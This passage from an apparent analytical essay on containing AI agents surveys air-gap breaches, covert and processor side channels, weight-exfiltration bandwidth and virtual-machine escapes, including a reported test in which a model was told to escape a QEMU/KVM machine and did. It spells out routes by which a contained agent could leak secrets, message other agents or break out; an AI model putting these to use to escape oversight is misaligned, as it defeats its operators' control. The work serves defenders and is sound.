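The first reports said that the army had received the drives during earthquake relief work. But in September, *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) reported that the army's investigation later found that a member of the force had brought in the infected drive outside normal procurement. Investigators could not trace where it came from. The army's rules required staff to scan outside drives on receipt and again during use, but nobody had checked this one for viruses before use. The case is a much clearer example of operational drift than agent.btz, because the design included the right control and daily practice had departed from it.

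A North Korean campaign shows that governments still invest in this route. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The tools use removable drives to relay commands and stolen files between connected and isolated computers. They also replace a user's files on the drive with malicious shortcuts of the same name. Park does not name any isolated network that the tools reached, so the campaign is evidence of intent rather than of a breach. But it combines USB drives, Windows and shortcuts, the same features that ESET found in 2021.

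### Connections that nobody knew about

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's staff were relying on a firewall rather than an air gap, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). They did not know about one of their connections, and the owner of an air gap can make the same mistake.

The plant's network was linked to the corporate network of its owner, FirstEnergy, which was connected to the outside world through the firewall. NRC (2003), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the firewall would have blocked Slammer. But a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's company, came in over that line, and spread through the corporate network to the plant, where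 its traffic stopped computers from communicating. The operators lost their safety display for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

The worm put nobody in danger, because it did not affect the plant's control and protection functions, the safety display had an analogue backup, and the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, as CBS News reported. But Edward Markey, a member of Congress, warned in a letter to the regulator that future worms would not attack only defueled plants (Markey, 2003).

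Several faults had to combine:

- Slammer exploited a bug in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch on 10 July 2002, more than six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. By January the missing patch counts as operational drift.
- The consultant's line was also drift if it came after somebody had judged the network safe behind its firewall. If it had been there from the start, it was a misconfiguration.
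- The plant's network had no firewall of its own and depended entirely on the corporate one. That was a design flaw, and FirstEnergy corrected it afterwards.

Correcting any one of these would probably have kept Slammer out of the plant's computers.

In a February 2002 security order, the regulator had also warned plant owners about outside connections that bypass their network protection. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Rasmussen described a similar problem at Zeebrugge, where separate departments each saw only part of the risk. After the infection, the plant began to require a written record of every external connection to its internal network.

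McGurk's 2011 testimony, whose main finding Byres quoted, suggests that unnoticed or tolerated connections were common. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's record, companies had an average of 11 direct connections between their operations and business networks, and up to 250 in the most extreme cases.

McGurk called these connections only "direct", although people sometimes describe them as undocumented. The difference matters because an unsafe connection that the company planned and recorded is a design flaw, while one missing from its records is more likely to be a misconfiguration or the result of drift. The assessments were voluntary, so the companies that asked for one may not have been typical. They might have been more careful than average or already suspected a problem.

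### What patches leave in place

Microsoft patched more than ten critical shortcut flaws in the decade before ESET's study, but attackers kept using shortcuts because a shortcut does not need a bug if a person can be fooled into opening it. ESET groups the ways malicious code starts on an isolated computer into three types: it runs automatically, a user starts it unknowingly, or somebody with physical access starts it on purpose. Only automatic execution depends on a vulnerability. Patching is therefore valuable because it leaves the attacker dependent on a person's mistake or cooperation, but it does not prevent the other two types.

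Removable media remain a way across air gaps because people need them. The Pentagon banned removable storage, but the ban did not last, according to Threatpost. Emptywheel noted that even the supposedly strict response to agent.btz did not stop people from carrying data out. Investigators suspected Chelsea Manning of using removable media to copy entire databases that later went to WikiLeaks.

Somebody also has to carry in patches, which adds to this traffic. Operators who limit deliveries give infected drives fewer chances to arrive, but they leave old bugs in place for longer.

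agent.btz used a design flaw in Windows, Stuxnet used a bug, and GoldenJackal's tools could rely on just a disguised file, but in each case a drive crossed the gap and nobody stopped what was on it. The advice in ESET (2021) is mostly about that crossing. It recommends disabling USB ports wherever people can work without them, cleaning every drive before it goes into an isolated computer, and preventing programs from running directly off removable drives. These measures would work against many attacks that use bugs nobody has discovered yet. The Japanese case shows their limit, because the rule about scanning drives gave no protection when staff did not scan them.

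### Breaches missing from the record

Security companies find much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send from customers' computers. Computers on an air-gapped network do not send such reports. ESET calls this a significant blind spot and says that it delays the discovery of new malware. Several of the 17 frameworks had been active for years before anyone publicly reported them.

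Chance plays a large part in which breaches come to light. The Japanese army found its infection after nearly a year because a soldier reported a slow computer, and the public heard about it 16 months after that. ESET identified the 2019 attack on the embassy only by working backwards from tools it found in 2022. Even a known attack can remain partly unexplained. According to Schneier on Security's *Ramsay Malware*, ESET could not work out how the operators of Ramsay, one of the 17 frameworks, retrieved the documents the malware collected on isolated computers.

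Antipov (2026), in *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети*, reported a case from June 2026 in which a China-linked group had spied inside an isolated network for ten years without anyone noticing. It is unclear whether the network had a true air gap or was only separated from the internet by other controls, so the case does not belong with the USB attacks. It still suggests that intrusions can go unnoticed for years, which is a reason to treat the public count of breaches as a minimum.

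Undetected attacks probably differ from the known ones. Malware that slows a computer down is easier to notice than malware that does not, and an insider who never uses a connected computer leaves less for a security company to find. The finding that every framework used USB drives therefore covers only detected attacks. It is good evidence about where a defender should begin, but it does not rule out the possibility that other routes have worked.

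### Whether air gaps work

People who call air gaps a myth may mean that real ones hardly exist, or that real ones do not protect anything. McGurk's assessments support the first claim, at least for the companies the department examined. They provide little evidence for the second, because networks with 11 connections to the office do not show how well a truly separate network resists attack.

The usual defence of air gaps is that they keep out nearly all attackers because breaching them takes so many resources. ESET argued in 2024 that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into one on the internet, and that only advanced persistent threat groups had built frameworks for it. These groups are skilled, well funded and often sponsored by governments. ESET thought it quite unusual that GoldenJackal had built two such toolsets in five years.

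The argument is sound within its limits, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. ESET has attributed only some of the frameworks to state groups with high confidence, SecurityWeek reported, and calls other attributions speculative or controversial. ESET's definition also skews the count toward spies, because it includes malware only if it has a covert offline channel to its operator, and few other people need one. An ordinary worm that crosses the air gap on a thumb drive and causes a week of disruption would not qualify. Criminals may also have little interest in networks that hold military plans, whatever an attack would cost.

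The individual cases suggest that getting in can take little effort. agent.btz was reportedly a variant of a common worm, and malware reached the Japanese army on a drive that one of its members brought to work. Controlling malware after it gets in is harder. Its operator has to wait for somebody to carry a drive across, perhaps several times, and cannot quickly correct a mistake. Half of the frameworks had no way to receive commands from outside, and most of the others accepted only a small set of commands.

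Air gaps do work, mainly by cutting the attacker off from the malware, but they are much less reliable at keeping malware out. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led ESET's study, says they add protection but are "not a silver bullet". *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the training organisation SANS, describes a shift toward treating isolation as a control objective rather than a fixed condition. That fits the cases of Davis-Besse and the Japanese army, where protections no longer matched what people believed about them.

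Air gaps have worked best by making it hard for operators to send new instructions to conventional malware inside the network. A capable agent would weaken this protection because it can make its own plans on the spot. It would still need a person or a forgotten cable to get anything out, so the checks on outgoing drives and connections matter more for an agent than they did for most of the malware in ESET's study.

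## Leaks through physical signals and shared hardware

A running computer gives off heat, noise, light and radio waves, and other programs can measure how long its work takes. These side effects can reveal data even if nobody has connected a cable or carried a drive out and every program has kept to its permissions. Such leaks don't require a defeated barrier, a wrong setting or a careless person, as other containment failures do.

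In a covert channel, a program that can read a secret deliberately varies something observable, such as how heavily it loads the machine in Lampson's example, and a partner decodes the pattern. In a side channel, the victim leaks information unknowingly through ordinary use. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck read a computer screen from tens of metres away by picking up its radio emissions with about $15 worth of equipment.

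An agent could use a covert channel to send out data it received for its task, or a side channel to infer the secrets of a program running nearby.

### Signals from air-gapped computers

Most research on leaks from air-gapped computers concerns covert channels. Malware on the isolated computer makes an ordinary component emit a faint pattern of sound, light, heat or radio waves, and a nearby phone, camera, radio receiver or second computer records it. *VisiSploit* (2016), which describes a channel that uses the computer's screen, reports that other researchers had reached roughly 5 to 10 metres with radio emissions, 15 metres with sound and 40 centimetres with heat. Most optical methods needed a line of sight. These channels are slow. In laboratories they have carried about 20 bits a second by inaudible sound, 480 by radio to a phone seven metres away, and up to 4,000 by a blinking indicator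 light.

These methods would probably work less well in an office, where people walk away with their phones, other machines make noise and the temperature changes for unrelated reasons. They are also harder to use from inside a virtual machine, because a guest may have no access to the real sound hardware, and other guests can disturb the precise timing that radio methods need.

Getting malware across an air gap once, which was all Stuxnet needed, is easier than communicating across it afterwards. Emission channels help only with communication. They need malware already inside the isolated network and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal and able to pass it on. Most also cannot carry commands back to the malware. *BitWhisper* (2015), which demonstrated communication by heat between neighbouring computers, noted that the earlier channels it reviewed worked in only one direction and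 gave no way into an isolated network.

Very little of this has turned up in real attacks. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware that communicated between computers by ultrasound, but in 2021 ESET still knew of no confirmed attack that used emissions. A leaked catalogue from the US National Security Agency included a radio link for air-gapped computers, but it relied on transmitters hidden in USB equipment that somebody had to plant, not on the computer's own emissions. This suggests that an agency able to get equipment into a building may prefer a purpose-built transmitter to a signal such as fan noise.

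The lack of known cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for USB drives, because investigators can recover an infected drive but not a sound or a flicker that has stopped.

### Virtual machines that share a processor

An attacker's program can steal data from another virtual machine without a microphone or a camera, because both run on the same processor. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work before they can confirm the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work still leaves traces, for instance in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. Another program can sometimes infer secret data from these traces by measuring how long its own operations take.

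Researchers discovered the first such flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in 2017, and the public learned of Spectre on 3 January 2018, according to VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Spectre let an attacker manipulate the processor's predictions so that a victim program exposed its own data. L1TF, which researchers reported to Intel the same day, threatened virtual machines more directly. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *L1TF*, the flaw works from inside a guest because instructions that the processor runs in advance bypass the mechanism that confines the guest to its own memory.

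For years, many people doubted that such attacks would work outside a laboratory. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues (2026) tested this on commercial clouds, using flaws known since January 2018. They rented virtual machines from Google through ordinary accounts, with no inside information, and used one to extract a web server's private encryption key from another. On a heavily loaded machine, all ten attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. The team had Google's permission and used a computer running only its own virtual machines, so no customer's data was at risk. Google confirmed that the computers its customers share use the same hardware and software. It also paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

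The attack worked because cloud providers had blocked the known ways of exploiting each old flaw without removing the causes. Hertogh and colleagues combined L1TF with a code pattern that developers had left in place because they considered it harmless by itself. Google had been monitoring for some attacks of this type since 2018 and had tried to remove the code pattern from its hypervisor in 2020, but neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected anything during several months of experiments. On Amazon's cloud, the same attack exposed only non-sensitive host data, because Amazon's hypervisor normally has no access to guests' memory.

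VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a guest virtual machine read the memory of QEMU, the device emulator, which runs on the host as an ordinary program. Processor makers had added protection against Spectre between the guest and the host's kernel, but not between the guest and QEMU. On one AMD processor, the attack read 32 bytes a second. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025) lists five generations of AMD's Zen processors and Intel's older Coffee Lake as affected. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the attack worked with default settings and took about 18 minutes to find and copy a disk encryption key.

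Researchers kept finding gaps in 2026, including in hardware that people thought was safe. Gordon's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (2026) describes how, in August, a team at MIT used a split-second gap in processors' existing protections to steal a Linux system's password file. In November, Google warned customers about three flaws in AMD's recent Turin server processors. AMD had said that this generation was not vulnerable to two of them, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Google had already blocked leaks between virtual machines, but customers still had to patch their own systems to stop leaks between programs inside the same virtual machine. An operator who runs an agent in the same virtual machine as a separate process that holds credentials depends on that patch. Neither Google nor AMD reported any exploitation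 of the flaws.

### Why these are design flaws, and what the fixes cost

Most of these weaknesses are design flaws in the strict sense of the sorting test. A processor's specification defines the results a program receives, and a processor that discards the work from a wrong prediction still delivers the right results. The specification doesn't cover the traces that the discarded work leaves behind. The chip therefore works as its designers intended, and it can still leak data when an operator runs it exactly as directed.

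Independent designers also produced the same weakness, so one company's coding mistake can't explain it. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major Spectre variants on processors from two companies that use RISC-V, an open alternative to the designs of Intel and Arm. Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (September 2026) reports a further variant that affects Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

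L1TF is a less clear example because it affected only certain Intel processors, and Intel corrected it in newer ones. Some processor faults could allow an escape rather than a leak. In May 2026 the Xen project warned that a fault in AMD's Zen 2 processors could let code in a guest gain the host's privileges. A fault that makes a processor run instructions with privileges they should not have is closer to a bug.

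A dispute over Cloudflare's Workers service shows how hard it can be to separate a flawed design from flawed code. The service runs different customers' programs in one shared process because they start faster that way. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledged that there was "no known complete defense against Spectre", whether a provider used processes, containers or virtual machines. So the company monitored programs for signs of an attack and moved suspicious ones into their own processes. In August 2026 researchers published an attack that had evaded this monitoring on the live service and copied a login token between two of their own programs at up to 12 bits a second. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that Cloudflare called the problem a limitation of its implementation, while the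 researchers called it a fundamental limit of the detection method. If the monitoring worked as Cloudflare specified, the researchers are right and the design was flawed. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it in the previous three years.

Removing the cause of a processor leak often slows the machine, because the leak comes from a feature that makes the processor fast. To stop L1TF completely on an affected chip, an operator has to switch off hardware support for managing guests' memory. Hertogh and colleagues say this slows machines so much that cloud providers settle for partial measures. Preventing two tasks from running on the same processor core at once also slows a machine significantly.

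Other fixes slow systems down less. The one for VMScape has little effect on performance in common situations, although Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that workloads that switch often between the hypervisor and its emulator slow down the most. Amazon keeps guests' memory away from the hypervisor, which protects against many flaws, including some undiscovered ones. Hertogh and colleagues rate the overhead of this approach as low, and Google deployed a similar defence after their attack. It is hard to decide which data to hide, however, and the hypervisor's own data stays exposed.

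Replacing old processors would remove L1TF, but cloud companies expect their hardware to last. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel machine types might still use affected processors. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit what the partial fixes left open, so relying on those fixes was an accepted risk. An operator who has not reviewed that decision since the attack became public has operational drift as well as a design flaw.

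### What a slow channel can carry

At 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to transmit. A terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 254 years. The table shows the same calculation for some of the speeds researchers have reported.

| Channel | Bits a second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers attack | 12 | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
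| VMScape | 256 | 1 second | 990 years |
| Round figure for comparison | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
| Attack on a RISC-V processor | 2,704 | 0.09 seconds | 94 years |
| Blinking indicator light | 4,000 | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |

These times assume a channel that never fails and an attacker who already knows where the key is. Finding the key usually takes much longer than copying it. VMScape could transmit a 256-bit key in a second, but the whole attack took 18 minutes.

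An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are far too large for such channels. A model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up a terabyte. Copying it in 30 days would require about 3 million bits a second, more than 700 times the fastest speed in the table. Even if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size, sending them at 1,000 bits a second would take 63 years.

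The threat to weights is therefore mostly indirect. A stolen key or access token may open the storage system that holds the weights, and the thief can then copy them over an ordinary network connection. Operators can reduce this risk with credentials that expire quickly, since a one-hour token would be useless by the end of a 15-hour attack. Expiry does not protect short secrets that nobody can change, such as the answers to a test that an agent is taking.

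### Whether agents make these channels more important

These channels need a program running on the inside, which an agent already is. The researchers who attacked Google's cloud made a similar point, saying that cloud companies' business model is "to provide remote code execution as a service", according to SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*.

Agents may also reduce some of the other obstacles. VUSec lists the usual reasons for doubting that processor leaks are a serious threat: exploiting them requires expert knowledge and very advanced techniques, they yield data slowly and unreliably, and the attacker has to share a processor with the victim. A capable agent could supply the expertise and keep working through a 15-hour attack. It could not extract data much faster, and it usually could not choose which other programs run on its processor.

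The common objection that somebody still has to receive the data is a strong one for emission channels. An agent on an isolated computer could make the machine hum or flicker, but this would achieve nothing unless a person or a compromised device nearby was recording. Keeping phones, cameras and connected computers out of the room removes most possible receivers.

The argument is weaker for processor leaks, because an agent that infers a neighbour's secret is itself the receiver. It would need another route to send the secret elsewhere, but it might be able to use a stolen password from inside the sandbox. Several agents on one physical machine could also use these leaks to communicate with each other, although they may have simpler options. In a 2026 test, supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages through a shared service.

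A better reason to give these channels low priority is that easier routes usually exist. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, argues that malware on a personal computer has much simpler ways to steal data than a Spectre attack, and most of the agent incidents CoSAI collected involved open paths. Root makes an exception for clouds, where strangers share machines, but still considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, has since recovered data from virtual machines protected this way, but it needs privileged software on the host, which a contained agent would not have unless it had already escaped.

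This reasoning applies only while easier routes are open. Once an operator has closed the network paths, removed the credentials and patched the hypervisor, an agent has fewer alternatives, so processor leaks matter most in the most carefully sealed environments. In those environments, the simplest precaution is to keep other people's secrets off the machine. Cloud companies already rent whole computers to single customers, which is how Hertogh and colleagues kept their experiments away from everybody else's data. Giving agents a dedicated computer loses the savings of shared hardware, but a leak would then expose little beyond the host's own data and whatever the operator had put on it.

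## Virtual machine escapes

A processor leak lets a guest read someone else's data, but a flaw in the hypervisor or its supporting programs can let a guest run code on the host and from there reach every other guest on the machine. Most virtual machine escapes begin with a bug, often a missing or incorrect check in code that handles data from the guest, whereas most processor leaks are design flaws.

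### Where a guest touches its host

A guest depends on its host for storage, network access, a display and memory, and a program on the host has to interpret each request for them. Whoever controls the guest can send any request, including ones that no normal operating system would produce. The host program therefore has to treat requests as untrusted input and check every length, address and file name before acting on a request.

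Emulated devices receive much of this input. Zhu, Yin and colleagues explain in *Detecting Virtualization Specific Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Environment* why these devices are hard to get right. A virtual network card has to behave like a physical one because the guest's operating system treats both the same way. In practice the virtual device tends to differ, because developers change some behaviour on purpose to get around technical difficulties and get other details wrong. Some behaviour is also dangerous to copy exactly. A physical device can run in an endless loop on its own circuits, but a virtual device that did the same would use up the host's processor time. Cloud customers usually control their guest's whole operating system, so they can address the virtual hardware directly and look for such differences.

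A virtual graphics card has to interpret long and varied drawing commands. Shared folders require the host to open files whose names come from the guest, and if the host checks a name badly, it can open a file outside the folder. To make virtual devices faster, developers sometimes run part of the device code in the host's kernel, where a mistake does more damage than it would in an ordinary program.

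A hypervisor must keep each guest's memory separate. Each guest uses its own memory addresses, and page tables translate them into real locations in the host's memory. A wrong entry in these tables can give a guest access to memory that belongs to the host or to another guest. Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own, makes memory management harder because the hypervisor must also imitate the processor's virtualization features.

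Management interfaces take input from administrators and customers rather than from code inside the guest. Chandramouli and colleagues cite XenServer 7.0 as an example. If an operator had upgraded it from an earlier release, an attacker on the management network might be able to use a directory account's credentials to take over a host.

### Escapes from 2007 to 2021

The table lists some of the escapes that researchers made public before 2022. The security blog Insinuator collected the cases up to 2012.

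| Year | Escape | Faulty component | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | vmftp | VMware's guest tools | File paths could lead outside the permitted folder |
| 2009 | Cloudburst | VMware's 3D graphics driver | Missing access control |
| 2011 | Virtunoid | KVM's hardware emulation | Use of memory that the program had already released |
| 2012 | VMDK Has Left the Building | Virtual disks in ESXi, VMware's server hypervisor | Design flaw |
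| 2012 | Sysret | Xen's interface for cooperating guests | Design flaw |
| 2016 | XSA-182 | Xen's page tables | Unsafe changes to existing entries |
| 2017 | XSA-212 | Xen's memory management | Inadequate check on a guest's request |
| 2021 | CVE-2021-29657 | KVM's nested virtualization | Guest could change data after KVM had checked it |

Only two of the seven cases in Insinuator's collection involved core functions such as scheduling and isolation. The other five were in added features and interfaces. Insinuator warned against concluding much from so few cases, but said that anyone looking for new escapes should start with added features and interfaces. A 2012 VMware advisory also covered a flaw in a virtual floppy drive, a device that few guests were likely to still need.

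The Xen flaws from 2016 and 2017 did not require a faulty device. Both affected paravirtualized guests, whose operating systems are written to work with the hypervisor. Operators liked this mode because it was fast, but it required complicated code to manage the guests' memory. Jeremie Boutoille reported the 2016 flaw, which let a guest gain write access to the tables that were supposed to confine it. Jann Horn of Google's security research team, Project Zero, reported the 2017 flaw, in which an inadequate check let a guest reach the hypervisor's memory. Xen's developers had introduced that check more than four years earlier, in a December 2012 fix for another flaw.

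Chandramouli and colleagues reproduced both attacks on a test machine. Each time, the attacking guest took over the privileged virtual machine that administers all the others and used it to open a web browser inside another guest.

The KVM flaw was much newer. Felix Wilhelm, also of Project Zero, found that KVM checked some settings while they were still in the guest's memory and copied them afterwards, so the guest could change them in between. This became exploitable in October 2020, when developers changed how KVM allocated memory. Wilhelm found the flaw about five months later, and developers patched it at the end of March 2021, so most production systems had probably never run the affected version.

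Wilhelm believed that this was the first public account of an escape through KVM that did not depend on a flaw in a program such as QEMU. Until then, most known flaws had been in QEMU, and all public attacks had exploited flaws there. QEMU runs on the host as an ordinary program, so an operator can restrict what it may do even after an attacker has taken it over, but KVM is part of the host's kernel, which nothing on the host confines. After finding a serious flaw, Wilhelm still needed several weeks to turn it into a working escape.

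### Where surveys find the faults

A list of famous escapes is biased towards flaws that someone thought worth naming. Surveys of vulnerability databases cover many more flaws, but most of those would not let a guest escape.

Gkortzis, Rizou and Spinellis, in *An empirical analysis of vulnerabilities in virtualization technologies*, sorted 540 vulnerability entries for eight hypervisors, up to July 2016. Almost 20% concerned permissions and access control, about 13% came from failures to check input, and roughly 10% each came from out-of-bounds memory access and poor resource management. Xen had 222 entries, but this does not show that it was the least safe product, because open-source projects discuss their flaws in public, while companies often fix theirs internally and publish few details.

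These categories describe the type of mistake but not where in the hypervisor it occurred. Zhu and colleagues came closer to identifying the location. They collected 314 reports on Xen and KVM up to December 2015 and sorted the 56 from that year into three groups. Twenty-five were errors in the logic of virtual hardware. Another 19 were problems with the host's resources, such as endless loops, and 12 involved saving or restoring a device's state, for instance when an operator moves a running guest to another computer.

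Chandramouli and colleagues sorted the 83 Xen and 20 KVM flaws from 2016 and 2017 by function. Memory management accounted for 40% of the Xen flaws and 25% of the KVM flaws. Input, output and networking accounted for another 29% of the Xen flaws and 20% of the KVM flaws.

The figures for KVM rest on only 20 cases and probably understate the problems with its devices, because the team searched the database for the words "Xen" and "KVM" and would have missed entries that mentioned only QEMU. The results also depend on which type of device most operators of each product used. For Xen, these were devices designed for cooperating guests, which accounted for 19 of its 24 input and output flaws. For KVM, they were fully emulated devices, which accounted for all four.

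*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted the published flaws in five newer programs that sandboxes use to isolate AI-written code. It found 11 between May 2024 and May 2026, compared with about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. Of the three programs that run small virtual machines, Amazon's Firecracker had two flaws, Cloud Hypervisor had two and libkrun had none.

Those numbers are low, but the record worsened in 2026. Both Firecracker flaws and one of the Cloud Hypervisor flaws appeared that year, and all three could potentially let a guest affect the host in the way an escape requires. No flaw of that kind had been published for either product before. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not treat libkrun's count of zero as a good result, because they found no academic study of libkrun and no public programme that tests it automatically with malformed input. The kernel's total includes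 many flaws that no guest could reach, but every one of these small virtual machines still depends on a host kernel.

### Demonstrations and attacks

Almost every escape described so far was a demonstration in which researchers attacked their own machines, reported the flaw and published an account after the maker had a chance to fix it. Some did it for money. In 2016, the Pwn2Own hacking contest offered an extra $75,000 for an escape from VMware Workstation. During the first two days of its 2026 Berlin event, the organisers paid $908,750 for 39 previously unknown flaws in various products, and ESXi was among the targets on the third day (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*).

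Demonstrations show that an escape is possible and give some idea of the effort involved. They are weak evidence of how often attackers use escapes, since criminals and spies have no reason to publish theirs and may have an easier way in.

The clearest case of real attacks involves VMware. On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three zero-days in ESXi and other products. Attackers could not exploit them directly over the internet because they first needed administrator rights inside a virtual machine (Rapid7, 2025). Kaspersky's *Three VMware vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team apparently saw an attack first. Neither Microsoft nor Broadcom named the attacker or the victim.

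The flaws were in familiar components. According to Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks*, one flaw was in shared folders and leaked memory from the host program that runs the guest. The most serious was in the channel through which guests and the host communicate. As in the KVM flaw Wilhelm found, the software checked data and used it later, after it could have changed. The third flaw let an attacker who had taken over the host program reach the hypervisor's kernel.

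Before 4 March, operators had no patch to install, so the bugs alone explained these attacks. After that, the outcome depended more on the operators. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, found about 41,450 affected ESXi servers in the first days and about 37,300 later the same week, according to CRN's *Researchers*. A 10% drop in a few days is not evidence of neglect, because updating a hypervisor usually means moving or stopping all of its virtual machines.

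The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in an account of a toolkit for attacking ESXi, cites a later Shadowserver count of about 30,000 servers that could still be vulnerable, a figure that is harder to excuse. The firm considers organisations running unsupported versions especially exposed. Ransomware groups have since started to use one of the three flaws. Operational drift better explains a breach when the host had gone many months without the patch, or when its owner had kept running it after support ended.

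Shadowserver can detect only servers that are reachable from the internet, so its count omits unpatched hosts behind firewalls. Those hosts are just as vulnerable to a hostile guest, because the attack starts inside the guest. A firewall therefore does little to protect a host from the agents running in its guests.

Products built for agents also fall behind on updates to their isolation software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of this software usually released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but the products that include it took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt a new version. The self-hosted edition of e2b, which runs agents' code in Firecracker, had not changed its default version of Firecracker for 399 days, so customers could install every e2b update and still run old isolation software.

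### Flaws found with AI in 2026

Until recently, finding a virtual machine escape required a specialist and a lot of time. In 2026, several teams reported that AI models had done much of that work.

Some of the flaws they found were in the usual places. The security firm Calif, which was pairing AI models with human experts, published an escape from QEMU and from UTM, a Mac program built on it, on 28 April (Ryan A., 2026, *QEMU and UTM Escape*). Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* reports that a workflow based on language models independently found a 2025 flaw in VirtualBox's virtual graphics device, the sort of component that had failed in Cloudburst. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, found a flaw in a management interface. According to its *Finding the blind spot*, an incomplete list of forbidden settings let a user with restricted rights pass settings to QEMU that the software should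 have blocked.

Other flaws were in the host's kernel, outside the hypervisor. Tencent's Zhuque Lab used AI to find Vghost, a flaw in the part of Linux that speeds up virtual devices. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) traces the flaw, which is about nine years old, to two changes that each seemed reasonable. In 2017 developers made the kernel record which memory regions it had already checked. In 2020 they moved another check to a later step, which the kernel skipped if it had a recorded result. Tencent released a fix on 3 August 2026. The flaw lets a guest attack its host only in one configuration, and nobody has reported an attack that used it.

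PwnEscape affected more systems. Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, during a contest in which the cloud company Vercel offered $1 million to people who could defeat its sandboxes. The host's network code failed to check part of the packets a guest sent. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Yibelo read pieces of host memory from Vercel's live service but took over a host only in a laboratory copy. Vercel said no contest entry had exposed a customer's files or secrets. By mid-October, developers had added the missing check to Linux, but the programmer who wrote the fix called it only a partial fix.

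In the broadest test, described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary QEMU and KVM virtual machine. The engineer counts three escapes, although the first only crashed the host.

That first attempt used Januscape, a flaw in KVM's memory management that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) says the flaw is 16 years old. It had become public on 7 July, but the engineer had not yet installed the patch. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* noted that a proof of concept was available but that nobody had reported real attacks.

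The second attempt succeeded against a host with every update available for its version of Debian Linux. Debian was still shipping an old version of libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to the network. The libslirp developers had already fixed two flaws that the model used, but they had not labeled one of the fixes as a security fix. This case does not fit neatly into either half of the VMware story. The flaws were not zero-days, because patches existed, but the operator had installed everything Debian provided, and the delay was Debian's. Under the sorting test, the operator's breach still counts as caused by a bug.

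For the third attempt, the engineer rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code. The model worked for about 12 hours and found new flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. By 26 August, when Trail of Bits published its account, developers had fixed the new KVM flaw used in the escape, but not the ones in QEMU and libslirp.

The test differed from real containment in ways that helped the model. The model ran outside the virtual machine and connected to it, because the engineer expected the virtual machine to crash. The host's protections against processor leaks were switched off, although the model's attempt to use such a leak failed. The engineer had also told the model to escape. The result is strong evidence that a current model can find and exploit hypervisor flaws, but weaker evidence about what an agent could do from inside a better-secured machine during normal work.

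The Januscape flaw was in KVM for 16 years, even though companies with a great deal to lose relied on that code and specialists such as Wilhelm had examined parts of it. A long record without a known escape is therefore weaker evidence of a hypervisor's security than it appears, especially now that a search takes a model hours rather than taking an expert weeks.

Nested virtualization appears repeatedly in this record. Wilhelm's flaw required it, and Januscape threatens hosts that offer it to their guests. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported another KVM flaw, which affects AMD computers that use nested virtualization. Researchers used the flaw to read 127 gigabytes of memory from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean. KVM enabled nested virtualization by default when Wilhelm wrote. Few agents need to run their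 own virtual machines, so most operators could switch it off without losing much.

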